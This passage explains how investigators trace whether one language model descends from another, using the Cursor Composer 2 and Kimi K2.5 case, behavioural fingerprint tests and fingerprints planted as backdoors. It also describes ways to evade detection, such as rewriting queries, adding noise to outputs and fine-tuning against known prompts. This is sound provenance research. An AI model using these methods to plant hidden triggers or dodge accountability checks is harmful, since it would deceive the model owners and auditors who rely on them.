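Yulun Du, Moonshot's head of pretraining, then examined Composer 2's tokenizer and reported that it was identical to Kimi's. *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2* quotes Du's conclusion that the model was "almost certainly the result of further fine-tuning of our model".

An investigator can compare tokenizers without seeing a model's weights if the service reports how many tokens each text contains. The investigator sends the service many short texts and compares its counts with those from Kimi's public tokenizer. Average token size isn't enough to identify the tokenizer, since Cursor says in a footnote to its launch post that Composer's tokens are about the same size as those of OpenAI's GPT models, which use a different tokenizer. The test needs unusual strings, such as long runs of spaces or rare Chinese words, which different tokenizers are likely to split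 differently.

Even a perfect tokenizer match doesn't prove descent, because Moonshot published the tokenizer along with the weights and anyone can train a new model with it. As with Solar, a mismatch wouldn't rule out descent either.

The match is more informative about which base Cursor used, assuming it started from an open model. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says the company considered several, including GLM-5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Those three have different tokenizers, so if Cursor kept its base model's tokenizer, a match with Kimi's rules out the other two. It might not distinguish Kimi K2.5 from the earlier Kimi K2, though, because developers often keep the same tokenizer across versions. The label in the network traffic did identify the version.

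Benchmark scores would have suggested that Composer 2 was not built on Kimi K2.5. The technical report compares ten models on CursorBench, a set of tasks from Cursor's own programming work. Composer 2 scored 61.3 and Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0, the lowest of the ten. The closest score to Composer 2's was 59.1, from OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex. Cursor's training had raised the model's score on these tasks so much that it no longer resembled the base model's.

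### Cursor confirms the base

Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, confirmed the connection within hours of Fynn's post. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) quotes co-founder Aman Sanger as saying "it was a miss to not mention the Kimi base". The article credits Moonshot employees with the discovery, but VentureBeat reports that Fynn's post came first. Cursor's technical report, published later in March, names Kimi K2.5 as the base model. Rush thanks the team behind it in *A technical report on Composer 2*, which announces the report.

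Cursor's admission settles whether Composer 2 descends from Kimi K2.5. Cursor knew how it had made the model, and its launch post had presented Composer 2 as its own achievement, so it had little reason to credit Moonshot falsely. A claim from Moonshot alone would have been weaker evidence, because Moonshot benefits if a popular product uses its model. The admission made a statistical fingerprint unnecessary, and none of the published accounts mentions one.

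A denial would have left outsiders with much weaker evidence: Fynn's record of a label that nobody could check any longer, and a tokenizer that anyone can reuse. Without Composer 2's weights, they couldn't have run the tests that Zhu and colleagues or Zeng and colleagues developed, so they would have had to rely on the model's answers to queries.

An auditor with access to the companies' records could have done far better. During reinforcement learning, the hosting company Fireworks AI ran the model while it attempted coding tasks. According to the technical report, Cursor uploaded only the changes to the weights after every training step, and the servers running the model rebuilt the latest version from this chain of updates. The changes to the 1.04-trillion-parameter model were so small that each upload took only a handful of gigabytes. If either company kept the updates, an auditor could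 follow the weights through all of reinforcement learning, then compare the starting checkpoint with Kimi's public weights.

### A quarter of the compute

Robinson also said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 had gone into the base model and that Cursor's own training used the rest. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) and VentureBeat report the figure this way, while The Decoder describes it as a quarter of the pretraining.

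Cursor started with all of Kimi's weights and continued training them, adding only some extra layers, trained from scratch, to speed up the model's output. The one-quarter figure therefore isn't Kimi's share of Composer 2's weights, whereas α in the Rio case did measure one parent's share of a weighted average. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of computing power to generate attempts at tasks, which doesn't itself change any weights. Cursor could therefore have supplied most of the computing power while leaving the weights fairly close to Kimi's.

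The figure also changes with each new version. If B is the compute that went into Kimi K2.5 and C is the compute that Cursor added, then

B / (B + C) = 0.25, so C = 3B.

*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5, has the same base. Cursor names Kimi K2.5 on its product page and says that 85% of the compute went into its own additional training. If Cursor calculated this figure the same way as the one for Composer 2, C is now about 5.7B, nearly twice as much as before, but Composer 2.5 is still a descendant of Kimi K2.5. Outsiders can't check either percentage by examining the finished model, because different amounts of compute can produce similar changes in the weights.

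### What the licence required

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 under a modified MIT licence. The standard MIT licence lets anyone use, modify and sell the work, provided that copies keep the copyright and permission notice. Moonshot added one condition for large commercial products. *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*, a discussion page from the time of the release, reproduces the wording. The condition applies to products or services that use the model "or any derivative works thereof" and have either

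- "more than 100 million monthly active users", or
- "more than 20 million US dollars" in monthly revenue.

The company behind such a product must "prominently display 'Kimi K2.5' on the user interface". Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), which covers the earlier Kimi K2, has the same thresholds but requires the name "Kimi K2", so the name a company must display depends on which version it used.

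Cursor appears to have been well below the first threshold. The Decoder cites more than one million daily users. But passing either threshold is enough, and the newsletter Natural 20 gives Cursor's reported annualized revenue as $2 billion. That is about $167 million a month, or eight times the revenue limit according to the blog WhyOps, which also says that "Kimi K2.5" appeared nowhere in Cursor's interface.

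Under the public licence alone, Cursor appears to have broken the display condition. The revenue figure is unofficial, but it would have to be eight times too high to change that conclusion. Cursor might argue that only revenue from Composer should count, since it also sells access to other companies' models. That reading is strained, because the condition refers to the revenue of the product that uses the model, and customers pay for Cursor as a whole.

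Moonshot later set stricter terms for some businesses in the licence for its successor model, Kimi K3. The licence, which Willison quotes in a July 2026 post, requires them to get Moonshot's agreement.

| | Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must meet the condition | Companies with large commercial products or services that use the model or a derivative | Companies with a "Model as a Service" business |
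| Size threshold | 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | $20 million in total revenue, including affiliates, over any 12 months |
| What the company must do | Display the model's name | Sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use |

The K3 revenue threshold is one-twelfth as high on an annual basis, and it counts the company's entire revenue instead of one product's. Outsiders would also find it harder to tell whether a company had complied, because a signed agreement may be confidential, while any user can look for "Kimi K2.5" on a screen.

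### Whether Cursor had permission

That problem had already come up with Composer 2. When Du reported the tokenizer match, he also publicly asked Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell why the company wasn't respecting the licence or paying fees, although the public licence doesn't charge any. According to a participant in the discussion *Cursor Composer 2 is just Kimi K2.5 with RL*, two other Moonshot employees said that Cursor's use was unlicensed and then deleted their posts.

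On 20 March, Moonshot's official Kimi account congratulated Cursor. The statement, which the software developer Willison (2026) reproduces in full, says that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks "as part of an authorized commercial partnership".

A copyright owner can license a work to the public on one set of terms and to a particular company on another, so a private agreement could have released Cursor from the duty to display Kimi's name. Moonshot's statement doesn't say whether the actual agreement did so, when it began or which companies signed it. The employees may not have known about an existing agreement, or the companies may have reached one after Fynn's discovery. VentureBeat accepts that the use was commercially licensed but doubts that Cursor originally met the attribution requirement.

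The public evidence therefore shows that Composer 2 descends from Kimi K2.5, but not that Cursor used Kimi without authorization. Both companies say the use was licensed, and Moonshot would normally be the one to complain if it weren't. Cursor's failure to credit Kimi at launch misled customers about the model's origin, whatever the agreement said.

No test of a model can show whether a private agreement exists. If two companies trained Kimi K2.5 the same way, one with Moonshot's permission and one without, their models could have identical weights and give identical answers. Du was right about where Composer 2 came from but, by Moonshot's later account, wrong about whether Cursor had permission.

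Investigators have to learn about agreements from documents and the people involved. In April 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives wrote to Anysphere and Airbnb about their use of Chinese models and asked for the companies' communications with the models' developers (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). In November the House Homeland Security Committee and House China Select Committee (2026) published their findings, including that much American use of Chinese open-weight models "is hard to track".

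The committees relied on company documents, briefings and written answers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). They reported that Airbnb and DoorDash, which also use Chinese models, had not paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one. That alone doesn't suggest a breach, because an open licence can allow a company to use a model without contacting its developer. In the parts of the report that Bot Mutiny reviewed, the committees didn't accuse Anysphere, Airbnb or DoorDash of breaking the law.

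## Behavioural tests for models that can only be queried

If Cursor had denied using Kimi K2.5, outsiders could have judged Composer 2's origin only from its answers. Asking a model for its name is unreliable, as the Rio case showed. Behavioural tests measure patterns in a model's output that are harder to notice and remove, such as which word it produces to continue an ordinary sentence.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) turned this idea into a statistical test. Fine-tuning usually changes only part of a model's behaviour, so a descendant should match its base model's continuations of random sentences more often than an unrelated model does. The investigator needs only the first token of each reply, without access to weights, training data or probabilities.

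### Counting matching next tokens

Let g be the suspect model, f the candidate base model, and c₁ to cₘ the controls, which are comparable models that g certainly doesn't descend from.

1. Draw T prompts at random. Nikolić and colleagues used unfinished sentences such as "The surgeon prepared the instruments for a delicate". They avoided prompts like "To be or not to", which almost every model continues the same way.
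2. Send each prompt to all the models and record the most likely next token.
3. Calculate μ, the share of prompts on which f and g give the same token, and μᵢ, the share on which control cᵢ and g do.
4. For each control, test the null hypothesis that μ is no greater than μᵢ.
5. Report a match only if every one of these null hypotheses fails.

Step 4 uses a z-test for the difference between two proportions. In its standard form,

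z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2p̄(1 − p̄) / T),

where p̄ is the average of μ and μᵢ. The denominator is the standard deviation that the difference would have if the two true rates were equal. A z above 1.64 gives a p-value below 0.05.

More controls mean more tests, which makes it more likely that at least one will reject a true null hypothesis by chance. The Holm–Bonferroni method corrects for this. For m tests, the investigator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until the largest, which has to be below 0.05.

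This correction isn't needed to keep the error rate at 5%, and it makes the test miss some descendants. A match already requires f to beat every control, so if even one control is really as close to g as f is, a false match requires an error in that control's test, which has at most a 5% chance. The formula for z also tends to be cautious. All the models receive the same prompts, and on an easy prompt both f and the control are likely to match g, so the difference between them usually varies less than the formula assumes.

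### A numerical example

Suppose an investigator sends 1,000 prompts and the suspect agrees with the candidate on 480 (48%). The table shows the results for three controls. For comparison, the pretrained models in one of the paper's benchmarks agreed with each other 33% of the time on average.

| Control | Agreement with the suspect | z | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 6.8 | 4 × 10⁻¹² | 0.017 |
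| B | 36% | 5.4 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.025 |
| C | 42% | 2.7 | 0.0035 | 0.05 |

All three p-values are below their thresholds, so the investigator reports a match.

If the investigator adds control D, which agrees with the suspect on 47% of the prompts, the test no longer finds a match, even though the suspect and the candidate haven't changed. The candidate still agrees with the suspect more often than D does, but z is only 0.45 and the p-value is 0.33. If the investigator then sends 20,000 prompts and the percentages stay the same, z rises to 2.0 and the p-value falls to 0.023, so the test finds a match again.

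### What the p-value means

A low p-value in this test indicates that the suspect is closer to the candidate than to the controls, but the suspect and candidate may still be unrelated. Among any group of unrelated models, one will usually be closest to the suspect, and if that happens to be the candidate, enough prompts will produce a tiny p-value. Unlike the shuffling test of Zhu and colleagues, this test therefore doesn't guarantee that independent models will rarely produce a low p-value.

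The choice of controls determines what a match proves. Two medical models may agree often because they learned from similar textbooks, and comparing them only with general-purpose models would make that agreement look like descent. Nikolić and colleagues recommend controls from the candidate's field with similar abilities. When they used only four randomly chosen controls, 55% of the reported matches were correct on a benchmark of general-purpose models, and fewer than 10% were correct on a more varied benchmark that included specialised models.

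A control can also be too closely related to the candidate. If it descends from the candidate, it will agree with the suspect nearly as often as the candidate does and hide a real relationship. Such a control is easy to choose by accident. The paper's list of the most similar pretrained models includes Qwen1.5-0.5B and Sailor-0.5B, which agreed on 61% of prompts. Sailor's developers made it by continuing to train Qwen1.5, so using it as a control could make the test miss a real fine-tune of Qwen1.5.

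In a dispute, both sides would have reasons to prefer particular controls. Agreeing on the list before anyone sees the results would limit their freedom to choose controls that favour their own case.

### How accurate the test was

Nikolić and colleagues built two benchmarks from popular models on Hugging Face. One has ten pretrained models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and 100 fine-tuned descendants. The other has 57 pretrained models with under a billion parameters, 383 descendants, and 148 models with no known parent in the collection. In the main experiment, they picked the pretrained model closest to each suspect, then tested whether it was significantly closer than all the others.

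Precision is the share of reported matches that are correct, and recall is another name for the true positive rate.

| Prompts per model | Precision, larger models | Recall, larger models | Precision, smaller models | Recall, smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90 to 95% and recall 80 to 90%. More prompts raised recall but lowered precision. As in the example with control D, a larger sample can detect smaller differences, including ones unrelated to descent.

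The true base model was the closest match for 93% of descendants in one benchmark and 89% in the other. For the rest, some other model agreed with the descendant more often than its base did, so using more prompts can't fix every error.

When the investigator named one candidate in advance, precision rose to nearly 100%, but this figure is too optimistic for a real accusation. The experiment paired each descendant with its true base and with a wrong one chosen at random. If the main test picks a wrong base 5% of the time and there are nine wrong bases, a randomly chosen wrong base will match the test's pick only about 0.6% of the time. Real accusers usually name a base because the suspected model already resembles it, which makes a coincidental match more likely.

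### Chat templates, system prompts and retrieval

Users of a commercial service rarely query a model on its own. The operator may add a system prompt, change how randomly the software picks each token, or use retrieval, which looks up documents and adds them to the user's question. These additions and settings can change every answer without changing the weights.

Shao and colleagues included these conditions in LeaFBench, a benchmark of 149 model instances built from seven pretrained models. Some instances have weights altered by methods such as fine-tuning, quantization or merging. Others keep the same weights but run with role-play instructions, requests for step-by-step reasoning, different sampling settings or retrieval. The benchmark also covers two ways of evading detection: a smaller model rewrites each query before the suspect receives it, or the operator adds random noise to the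 suspect's output scores. Testing all 149 instances against 13 source models gives 1,937 pairs.

On this benchmark, the best black-box method found 36% of descendants and the best white-box method found 99%. System prompts and retrieval probably explain part of this gap, because neither affects a direct comparison of weights.

Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, found that next-token agreement is especially sensitive to chat templates. They tested 770 pairs drawn from 56 models, and 98 of the pairs were related. The agreement rate had an AUC of 0.556, barely better than guessing, when they queried each model in its usual format, and 0.988 when they sent every model prompts without a template.

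This is probably because a pretrained model continues an unfinished sentence, while a chat model that receives the same sentence as a user's message may comment on it or ask what the user wants. The models' first tokens then differ even if their weights are nearly the same. Using the base model's chat version as the source helped somewhat, raising the AUC from 0.461 to 0.722.

Zhang and colleagues scored each pair by its agreement rate alone, without the controls that Nikolić and colleagues consider essential. Controls queried through similar templates might have recovered some of the lost accuracy. But outsiders usually can't remove the template from a hosted service, so the results with plain prompts are weak evidence about a case like Composer 2.

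### Prompts chosen to separate models

Random prompts are inefficient because many get the same answer from most models. Newer methods search for prompts on which the base model behaves distinctively.

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called LLMPrint. Each prompt begins with the instruction "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary" and ends with a string of tokens found by an automated search. Starting from a pair of words, the search adjusts the string until the base model gives one of them a slightly higher probability than the other, while keeping all other words unlikely. A descendant should usually keep this slight preference, and an unrelated model often shouldn't share it.

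The investigator repeats this for about 300 word pairs and counts how many of the base model's preferences the suspect shares. If the service doesn't reveal probabilities, the investigator can send each prompt 100 times and see which word comes up more often. That takes 30,000 queries, which ran in about 28 minutes on the paper's hardware. The suspect counts as a match if its score exceeds

τ = a + z·s,

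where a and s are the average and standard deviation of the scores of unrelated models, and z sets how strict the test is.

Hu and colleagues tested LLMPrint on five base models and 693 variants, 463 of them further trained and 230 quantized. With access only to the generated text, it found between 81% and 98% of descendants, depending on the base model and type of variant. The false positive rate never exceeded 1.5%. The further-trained descendants it missed had often lost general ability. For example, the missed fine-tunes of Mistral 7B scored about 20% lower than Mistral on standard benchmarks.

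The hundreds of unrelated models in these tests were variants of the other four base models, so they represent only a few separate training histories. The low false positive rate shows that LLMPrint can tell these five base models apart, but not how it would treat an independent model trained on the same data as the base.

LLMPrint also depends on keeping its prompts secret. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned descendants to reverse the preferences on the exact prompts, the descendants could evade detection completely. When the simulated copier knew only the general method, nearly all descendants remained detectable. An accuser who publishes the prompts as evidence therefore makes them much less useful against the next copier.

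#### Shared mistakes

Stemma, a method by Zhang and colleagues, uses multiple-choice questions that the base model gets wrong. A shared wrong answer is more distinctive than a shared correct one, which is weak evidence of descent because capable models often agree on correct answers anyway. The name comes from the study of manuscripts, in which scholars use inherited variants to work out which copy came from which.

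1. Give the base model 3,000 questions from MMLU, a standard test of knowledge. Ask each question four times, rotating the order of the four options.
2. Keep the questions on which the base model chooses the same wrong answer in more than half of the orders, and an unrelated model chooses it in fewer than half.
3. Select 40 of these, favouring questions on which the base model strongly prefers its wrong answer and the unrelated model rarely chooses it.
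4. Ask the suspect these 40 questions in all four orders. The score is the share of the 160 replies that repeat the base model's mistake.

On the 770 pairs, this method found 87.8% of the related ones at a 1% false positive rate, with an AUC of 0.967. With 40 randomly selected questions, it found only 14.3%, so nearly all of its detection power comes from how the questions are selected.

The 1% false positive rate is an average over easy and hard cases. Three of the benchmark's seven families come from Alibaba's Qwen series, so 96 of the 672 unrelated pairs consist of two separately developed Qwen models. A 1% rate allows six false positives in total. If all six were among these 96 pairs, the rate for them would be about 6%.

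Stemma also remained accurate when Zhang and colleagues added system prompts, role-play instructions and retrieval, and varied the sampling settings. Across 1,260 pairs, it found 93.5% of the related ones at a 1% false positive rate. This detection rate is higher than in the main test because all the suspects were the original pretrained and chat models, without the merges, quantized copies and specialised fine-tunes of the main benchmark.

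The table shows how the other methods did on the 770 pairs. LLMmap compares models' replies to eight fixed questions, and ZeroPrint measures how replies change when some words in the prompt change. Detection rates are at a 1% false positive rate.

| Method | AUC, usual format | Descendants found, usual format | AUC, plain prompts | Descendants found, plain prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stemma | 0.967 | 88% | 0.965 | 90% |
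| Next-token agreement | 0.556 | 19% | 0.988 | 82% |
| ZeroPrint | 0.617 | 19% | 0.807 | 13% |
| LLMmap | 0.665 | 10% | 0.652 | 4% |
| LLMPrint, reduced version | 0.516 | 7% | 0.625 | 8% |

The result for LLMPrint isn't a fair test of the full method. Running that would have taken more than 240 days on one graphics card, so Zhang and colleagues used a third of the word pairs (100 instead of 300) and a fifth of the search steps. They also designed both Stemma and the benchmark. The most useful comparison is within the row for next-token agreement, where the same test on the same models went from very good to nearly useless when only the prompt format changed.

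### When shared training data looks like descent

All these methods assume that independent models behave differently enough to tell apart. The main threat to that assumption is shared training data.

*TokenPrint* compares models on 250 short prompts, such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is". For each prompt, it lists the 20 tokens that each model ranks highest, then divides the number of tokens the two lists share by the number of different tokens they contain. If the lists share 13 tokens, they contain 27 different tokens, so the similarity is 13/27, or 0.48.

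The study includes three Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI trained on the same data in the same order. They differ in size and share no weights, yet their average similarity was 0.48, higher than the 0.39 average between three fine-tuned models and their actual bases. Pairs with no documented relationship averaged 0.22.

This doesn't quite show that shared data makes models more alike than shared weights do. Some of the similarity comes from tokens that a model ranks highly whatever the prompt. To estimate that part, the researchers compared one model's list for a prompt with the other model's list for a different prompt. Subtracting this estimate left 0.35 for the identical-data pairs and 0.33 for the fine-tunes, a difference that means little with only three pairs in each group.

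The three fine-tunes were also unusual because DeepSeek had trained them heavily on another model's answers. Their similarities to their bases were 0.57, 0.31 and 0.29. Ordinary chat versions of Qwen2.5 were much closer to their bases, at 0.76 for the 7B model and 0.81 for the 32B model. Pythia pairs trained on identical data reached at most 0.51. In this set of models, a similarity near 0.8 is therefore good evidence of descent, but one between 0.3 and 0.5 could come from either inherited weights or shared data.

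#### Ruling out other explanations

The Pythia models share a tokenizer and training recipe as well as data, so the researchers also compared them with other models trained on the same text collection, the Pile. For this comparison, they used only the models' final outputs and again subtracted the part of the similarity that doesn't depend on the prompt.

| Compared with Pythia | Main difference from Pythia | Similarity |
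|---|---|---|
| Other Pythia models | Size | 0.43 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | Separate project at the same organisation | 0.43 |
| RWKV-4-Pile | A different kind of network | 0.43 |
| Cerebras-GPT | Organisation, tokenizer and training recipe | 0.35 |

The reference pairs with no documented relationship scored 0.15, so shared data appears to produce much of the resemblance, even between very different designs. The resemblance also develops early. After 0.7% of their training, two Pythia models had a corrected similarity of 0.25. At that point, the right answer was among their 20 highest-ranked tokens for only 2% of factual prompts, so knowing the same facts can't explain the similarity.

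*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also reports that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant. This fits what Zhu and colleagues found with Code Llama.

The ideal control for a behavioural test is an independent model trained on the candidate's data. Outsiders rarely have that data, but the developer's models in other sizes may be reasonable substitute controls if they were trained separately. A suspect that only shares data with Qwen2.5-32B should also be fairly close to Qwen2.5-14B, while one that inherited the 32B model's weights should be clearly closer to the 32B model. In *TokenPrint*, for example, a model that DeepSeek built on Qwen2.5-32B had a similarity of 0.57 to its base and 0.45 to Qwen2.5-14B.

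### One parent by weights, another by outputs

Distillation makes the problem harder because it deliberately transfers behaviour. In early 2025 DeepSeek released several smaller models alongside its reasoning model R1. It made them by training existing Qwen and Llama models on answers generated by R1. The weights of each distilled model therefore derive from a Qwen or Llama model, while R1 supplied only training data.

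*TokenPrint* compared five of these models with 33 possible relatives each. It ranked the true base first for only one model and second for the other four. For two of those four, the closest match was the official chat version of the same base, a near miss because it shares the base's weights. The 14B model shows more clearly how distillation can confuse the test. It was slightly closer to DeepSeek's distilled 32B model (0.47) than to its own base, Qwen2.5-14B (0.46). Alibaba had trained the two bases separately, but DeepSeek had trained both distilled models on R1's answers.

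The researchers also tested whether the distilled Llama model resembled its teacher by comparing it with DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek developed R1. They sampled V3's first token 24 times for each prompt through DeepSeek's paid service. The distilled model's top answer matched V3's on 79% of prompts, compared with 69% for Llama 3.1 8B. Distillation apparently raised agreement with V3 by ten percentage points without passing on any of DeepSeek's weights.

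The researchers could see that shift only because they knew which Llama model to use for comparison. Qwen3-14B agreed with V3 on 86% of prompts and InternLM2.5 did so on 85%, both at least as often as any of the distilled models. As a group, the distilled models didn't differ significantly from the other models tested (p = 0.13). High agreement with V3 would therefore have been poor evidence that a model had learned from DeepSeek's outputs, and worse evidence that it had inherited DeepSeek's weights.

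A match with the teacher is a false positive if the accuser claims that someone copied the teacher's weights, but it may be correct if the claim is that someone trained on the teacher's answers, which some companies' terms forbid. In September 2026, The Next Web reported that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". That accusation concerns the use of outputs, so comparing weights could neither confirm nor refute it.

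Better scoring can't fully remove this ambiguity. *TokenPrint* gives a short proof. If inheriting weights and training independently on overlapping data can lead to the same answers on every prompt in a test, any score calculated from those answers will be the same in both cases, so it can't reveal which one happened. Investigators can reduce the problem by choosing prompts that the two histories would probably lead a model to answer differently.

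### Testing for the order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues look for signs of the order of a model's training examples. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so independent models are unlikely to share an order even if they were trained on the same text. A model tends to retain recent examples better than early ones, which leaves a faint trace of the order in the finished model and its descendants. The method is named after palimpsests, old manuscripts on which traces of erased writing survive beneath newer text.

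The base model's developer takes a random sample of training examples and records each one's position in the training order. The developer then computes the log-likelihood that the suspect model assigns to each example, which is higher for text the model predicts better. The test statistic is the rank correlation ρ between the log-likelihoods and the positions. If the suspect descends from the base model, later examples should have slightly higher log-likelihoods, so ρ should be positive.

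If the suspect is independent of the base model's training run, the shuffled order is unrelated to anything in the suspect, and ρ should be close to 0. The p-value comes from

t = ρ √((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²)),

which follows a t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. Suppose ρ is only 0.02. With 1,000 examples, t is 0.63 and the p-value is 0.26, which is no evidence at all. With 100,000 examples, t is 6.3 and the p-value is about 10⁻¹⁰.

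Some texts are easier to predict than others for every model, which adds noise. The developer can reduce this noise by subtracting an unrelated reference model's log-likelihoods. The reference model has a different role from the controls used by Nikolić and colleagues. A poorly chosen reference model makes the test less sensitive but doesn't cause false positives, because it is also unrelated to the shuffled order.

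Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo base models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The developers of both model families have published their training data and its order. The p-value was about 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. The researchers also compared two independent Pythia models of the same size, trained on separately shuffled versions of the same dataset. The correlation was close to 0, although the similar data would have made the two models look related in many other behavioural tests.

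The null hypothesis is that the suspect is independent of the training order, so a small p-value doesn't necessarily mean the suspect inherited weights. As *TokenPrint* points out, Pythia models of different sizes saw the same data in the same order. The test could therefore link two of them even though neither descends from the other. Someone who trained a new model on OLMo's published data in its published order might also trigger a match. A company that shuffled its own data wouldn't have this problem.

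Distillation could conceivably leave a trace too, because text generated by a model carries some information about the order of its training data. In a second version of the test, Kuditipudi and colleagues use only generated text. The developer repeats the last part of training, perhaps 1%, several times from a late checkpoint, with the data in a different order each time. If the suspect text came from a descendant of the original model, it should be unusually likely under the original compared with the retrained copies. This can work with a few hundred tokens of text. Another version, which looks for phrases from different parts of the training data, needs less computation but several hundred thousand tokens.

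Both versions require the training record, so for most open-weight models only the developer can run them. Moonshot could in principle have tested Composer 2 this way, since it knows the order of Kimi K2.5's training data. It would have needed either to estimate the probabilities Composer 2 assigns to particular texts, which is difficult through a code editor, or to retrain part of a trillion-parameter model several times. Cursor's additional training on code might also have weakened the trace. A developer can avoid some of these difficulties by training a secret response into the model before releasing it.

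## Fingerprints and watermarks planted before release

The tests described so far look for intrinsic fingerprints, which are traits that no one deliberately gave the model. Developers can also plant fingerprints or watermarks before release. A planted fingerprint is a secret answer to a secret prompt, and a watermark is a faint statistical signal in the model's text that only someone with the key can measure.

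An owner can look for a planted fingerprint or watermark in a suspect model's replies, without access to its weights. The mark can also help show which model descends from the other, which most weight comparisons don't establish. If Moonshot had planted one in Kimi K2.5 before release and Composer 2 had responded to it, a common ancestor could not have explained the match.

### Secret prompts and secret answers

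*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early method for language models. The publisher picks a piece of text as a private key and briefly fine-tunes the model until it responds to the key with a particular reply. Security researchers call this kind of hidden response a backdoor. The paper reports that the method did not affect the normal behaviour of 11 popular models and that the fingerprint persisted through further fine-tuning.

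Later designs changed what the model has to memorise. Cai and colleagues (2024) built fingerprints from tokens that were rare in the model's training data. Ordinary text seldom contains such tokens, so teaching the model a new response to them should have little effect on its other behaviour, and later fine-tuning should be less likely to overwrite that response.

In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) wanted to plant thousands of fingerprints in one model. A large stock is useful because, as with LLMPrint, prompts lose much of their value once someone reveals them as evidence. Earlier methods that used ordinary English prompts had planted at most about 100 fingerprints per model.

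1. Have a language model write the beginning of an ordinary English sentence, 16 tokens long. This is the secret prompt.
2. Rank the possible next tokens by the probability that the model to be marked gives them.
3. Set aside the top-ranked tokens that together account for 80% of the probability.
4. Choose one of the next three tokens at random. This is the secret answer.
5. Fine-tune the model to give that answer, while mixing in ordinary text and pulling the weights back towards the original to limit side effects.

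Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 fingerprints in Llama 3.1 8B with little loss in its benchmark scores. Each fingerprint pairs a prompt with a secret answer that is unusual but still makes sense. For example, most models would probably continue "Proteins are the building blocks of life, and they play a vital role" with "in", but the secret answer begins with "as".

### The chance of an accidental match

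Suppose the owner sends a suspect n secret prompts and gets k secret answers. For each prompt, the owner had picked the answer at random from w candidates, with w = 3 in the method above. An independent model's reply can't depend on that choice, so it matches with a probability of at most 1/w. The chance of at least k matches is then at most

Σ C(n, j) · (1/w)ʲ · (1 − 1/w)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n,

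where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j prompts out of n. Nasery and colleagues use a simpler but looser limit, which applies when k/n is above 1/w:

exp(−2n(k/n − 1/w)²).

The table gives both for w = 3.

| Prompts sent | Secret answers received | Chance for an independent model, at most | Simpler limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.003 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |
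| 100 | 50 | 0.0004 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 60 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 7 × 10⁻⁷ |

Five matches out of ten are weak evidence, while 60 out of 100 practically rule out coincidence. The guarantee comes from the owner's random choice, much as it comes from the random starting weights in Zhu and colleagues' shuffling test. It holds however the developer trained the suspect model, so shared training data can't produce false positives, although it can in ordinary behavioural tests.

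The real chance is usually lower. Before fingerprinting, Llama 3.1 8B assigned the secret answers an average probability of 1.4%, and most of the other unmarked models that Nasery and colleagues tested assigned most of the answers less than 10%. These measurements apply only to the models tested, while the limit of one in three holds for any independent model. A larger w would strengthen the guarantee, but it would also make the answers stranger and eventually reduce benchmark scores.

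### What happens to fingerprints after release

Fine-tuning erases some fingerprints. Nasery and colleagues planted 1,024 fingerprints in Llama 3.1 8B, then trained it on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with responses. The model still gave 77% of the secret answers, compared with 9% when the answers were random tokens. The owner has to trade durability against quality. Without the measures in step 5 that limit side effects, 97% of the fingerprints survived, but the model's average benchmark score fell from 61.1 to 58.0.

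Merging erases more of the mark as the marked model's share shrinks. The table shows results for weighted averages of the marked model and Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Marked model's share | Secret answers that survive |
|---|---|
| 90% | 95% |
| 70% | 86% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 10% | 5% |

In an even merge, about 626 of the 1,024 fingerprint answers survive (61%), and the chance of an independent model giving that many is below 10⁻⁶⁸. With a 20% share, the survival rate falls below the one in three that the guarantee allows for chance, so the owner would have to rely on controls again, comparing the result with the lower rates measured in unmarked models. Nex's share of Rio was 57 to 59%, so if Nex-AGI had planted fingerprints this way, they would probably have been easy to find in Rio.

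The older methods did worse in other tests. *KinGuard* (2026), which promotes a rival method, reports that fine-tuning on small instruction sets completely erased the fingerprints of Chain & Hash, a 2024 method by Russinovich and Salem, and made those of *Instructional Fingerprinting* unreliable. Merging with a mathematics model quickly removed both. However, Nasery and colleagues cite an earlier study that found instructional fingerprints fairly robust to merging.

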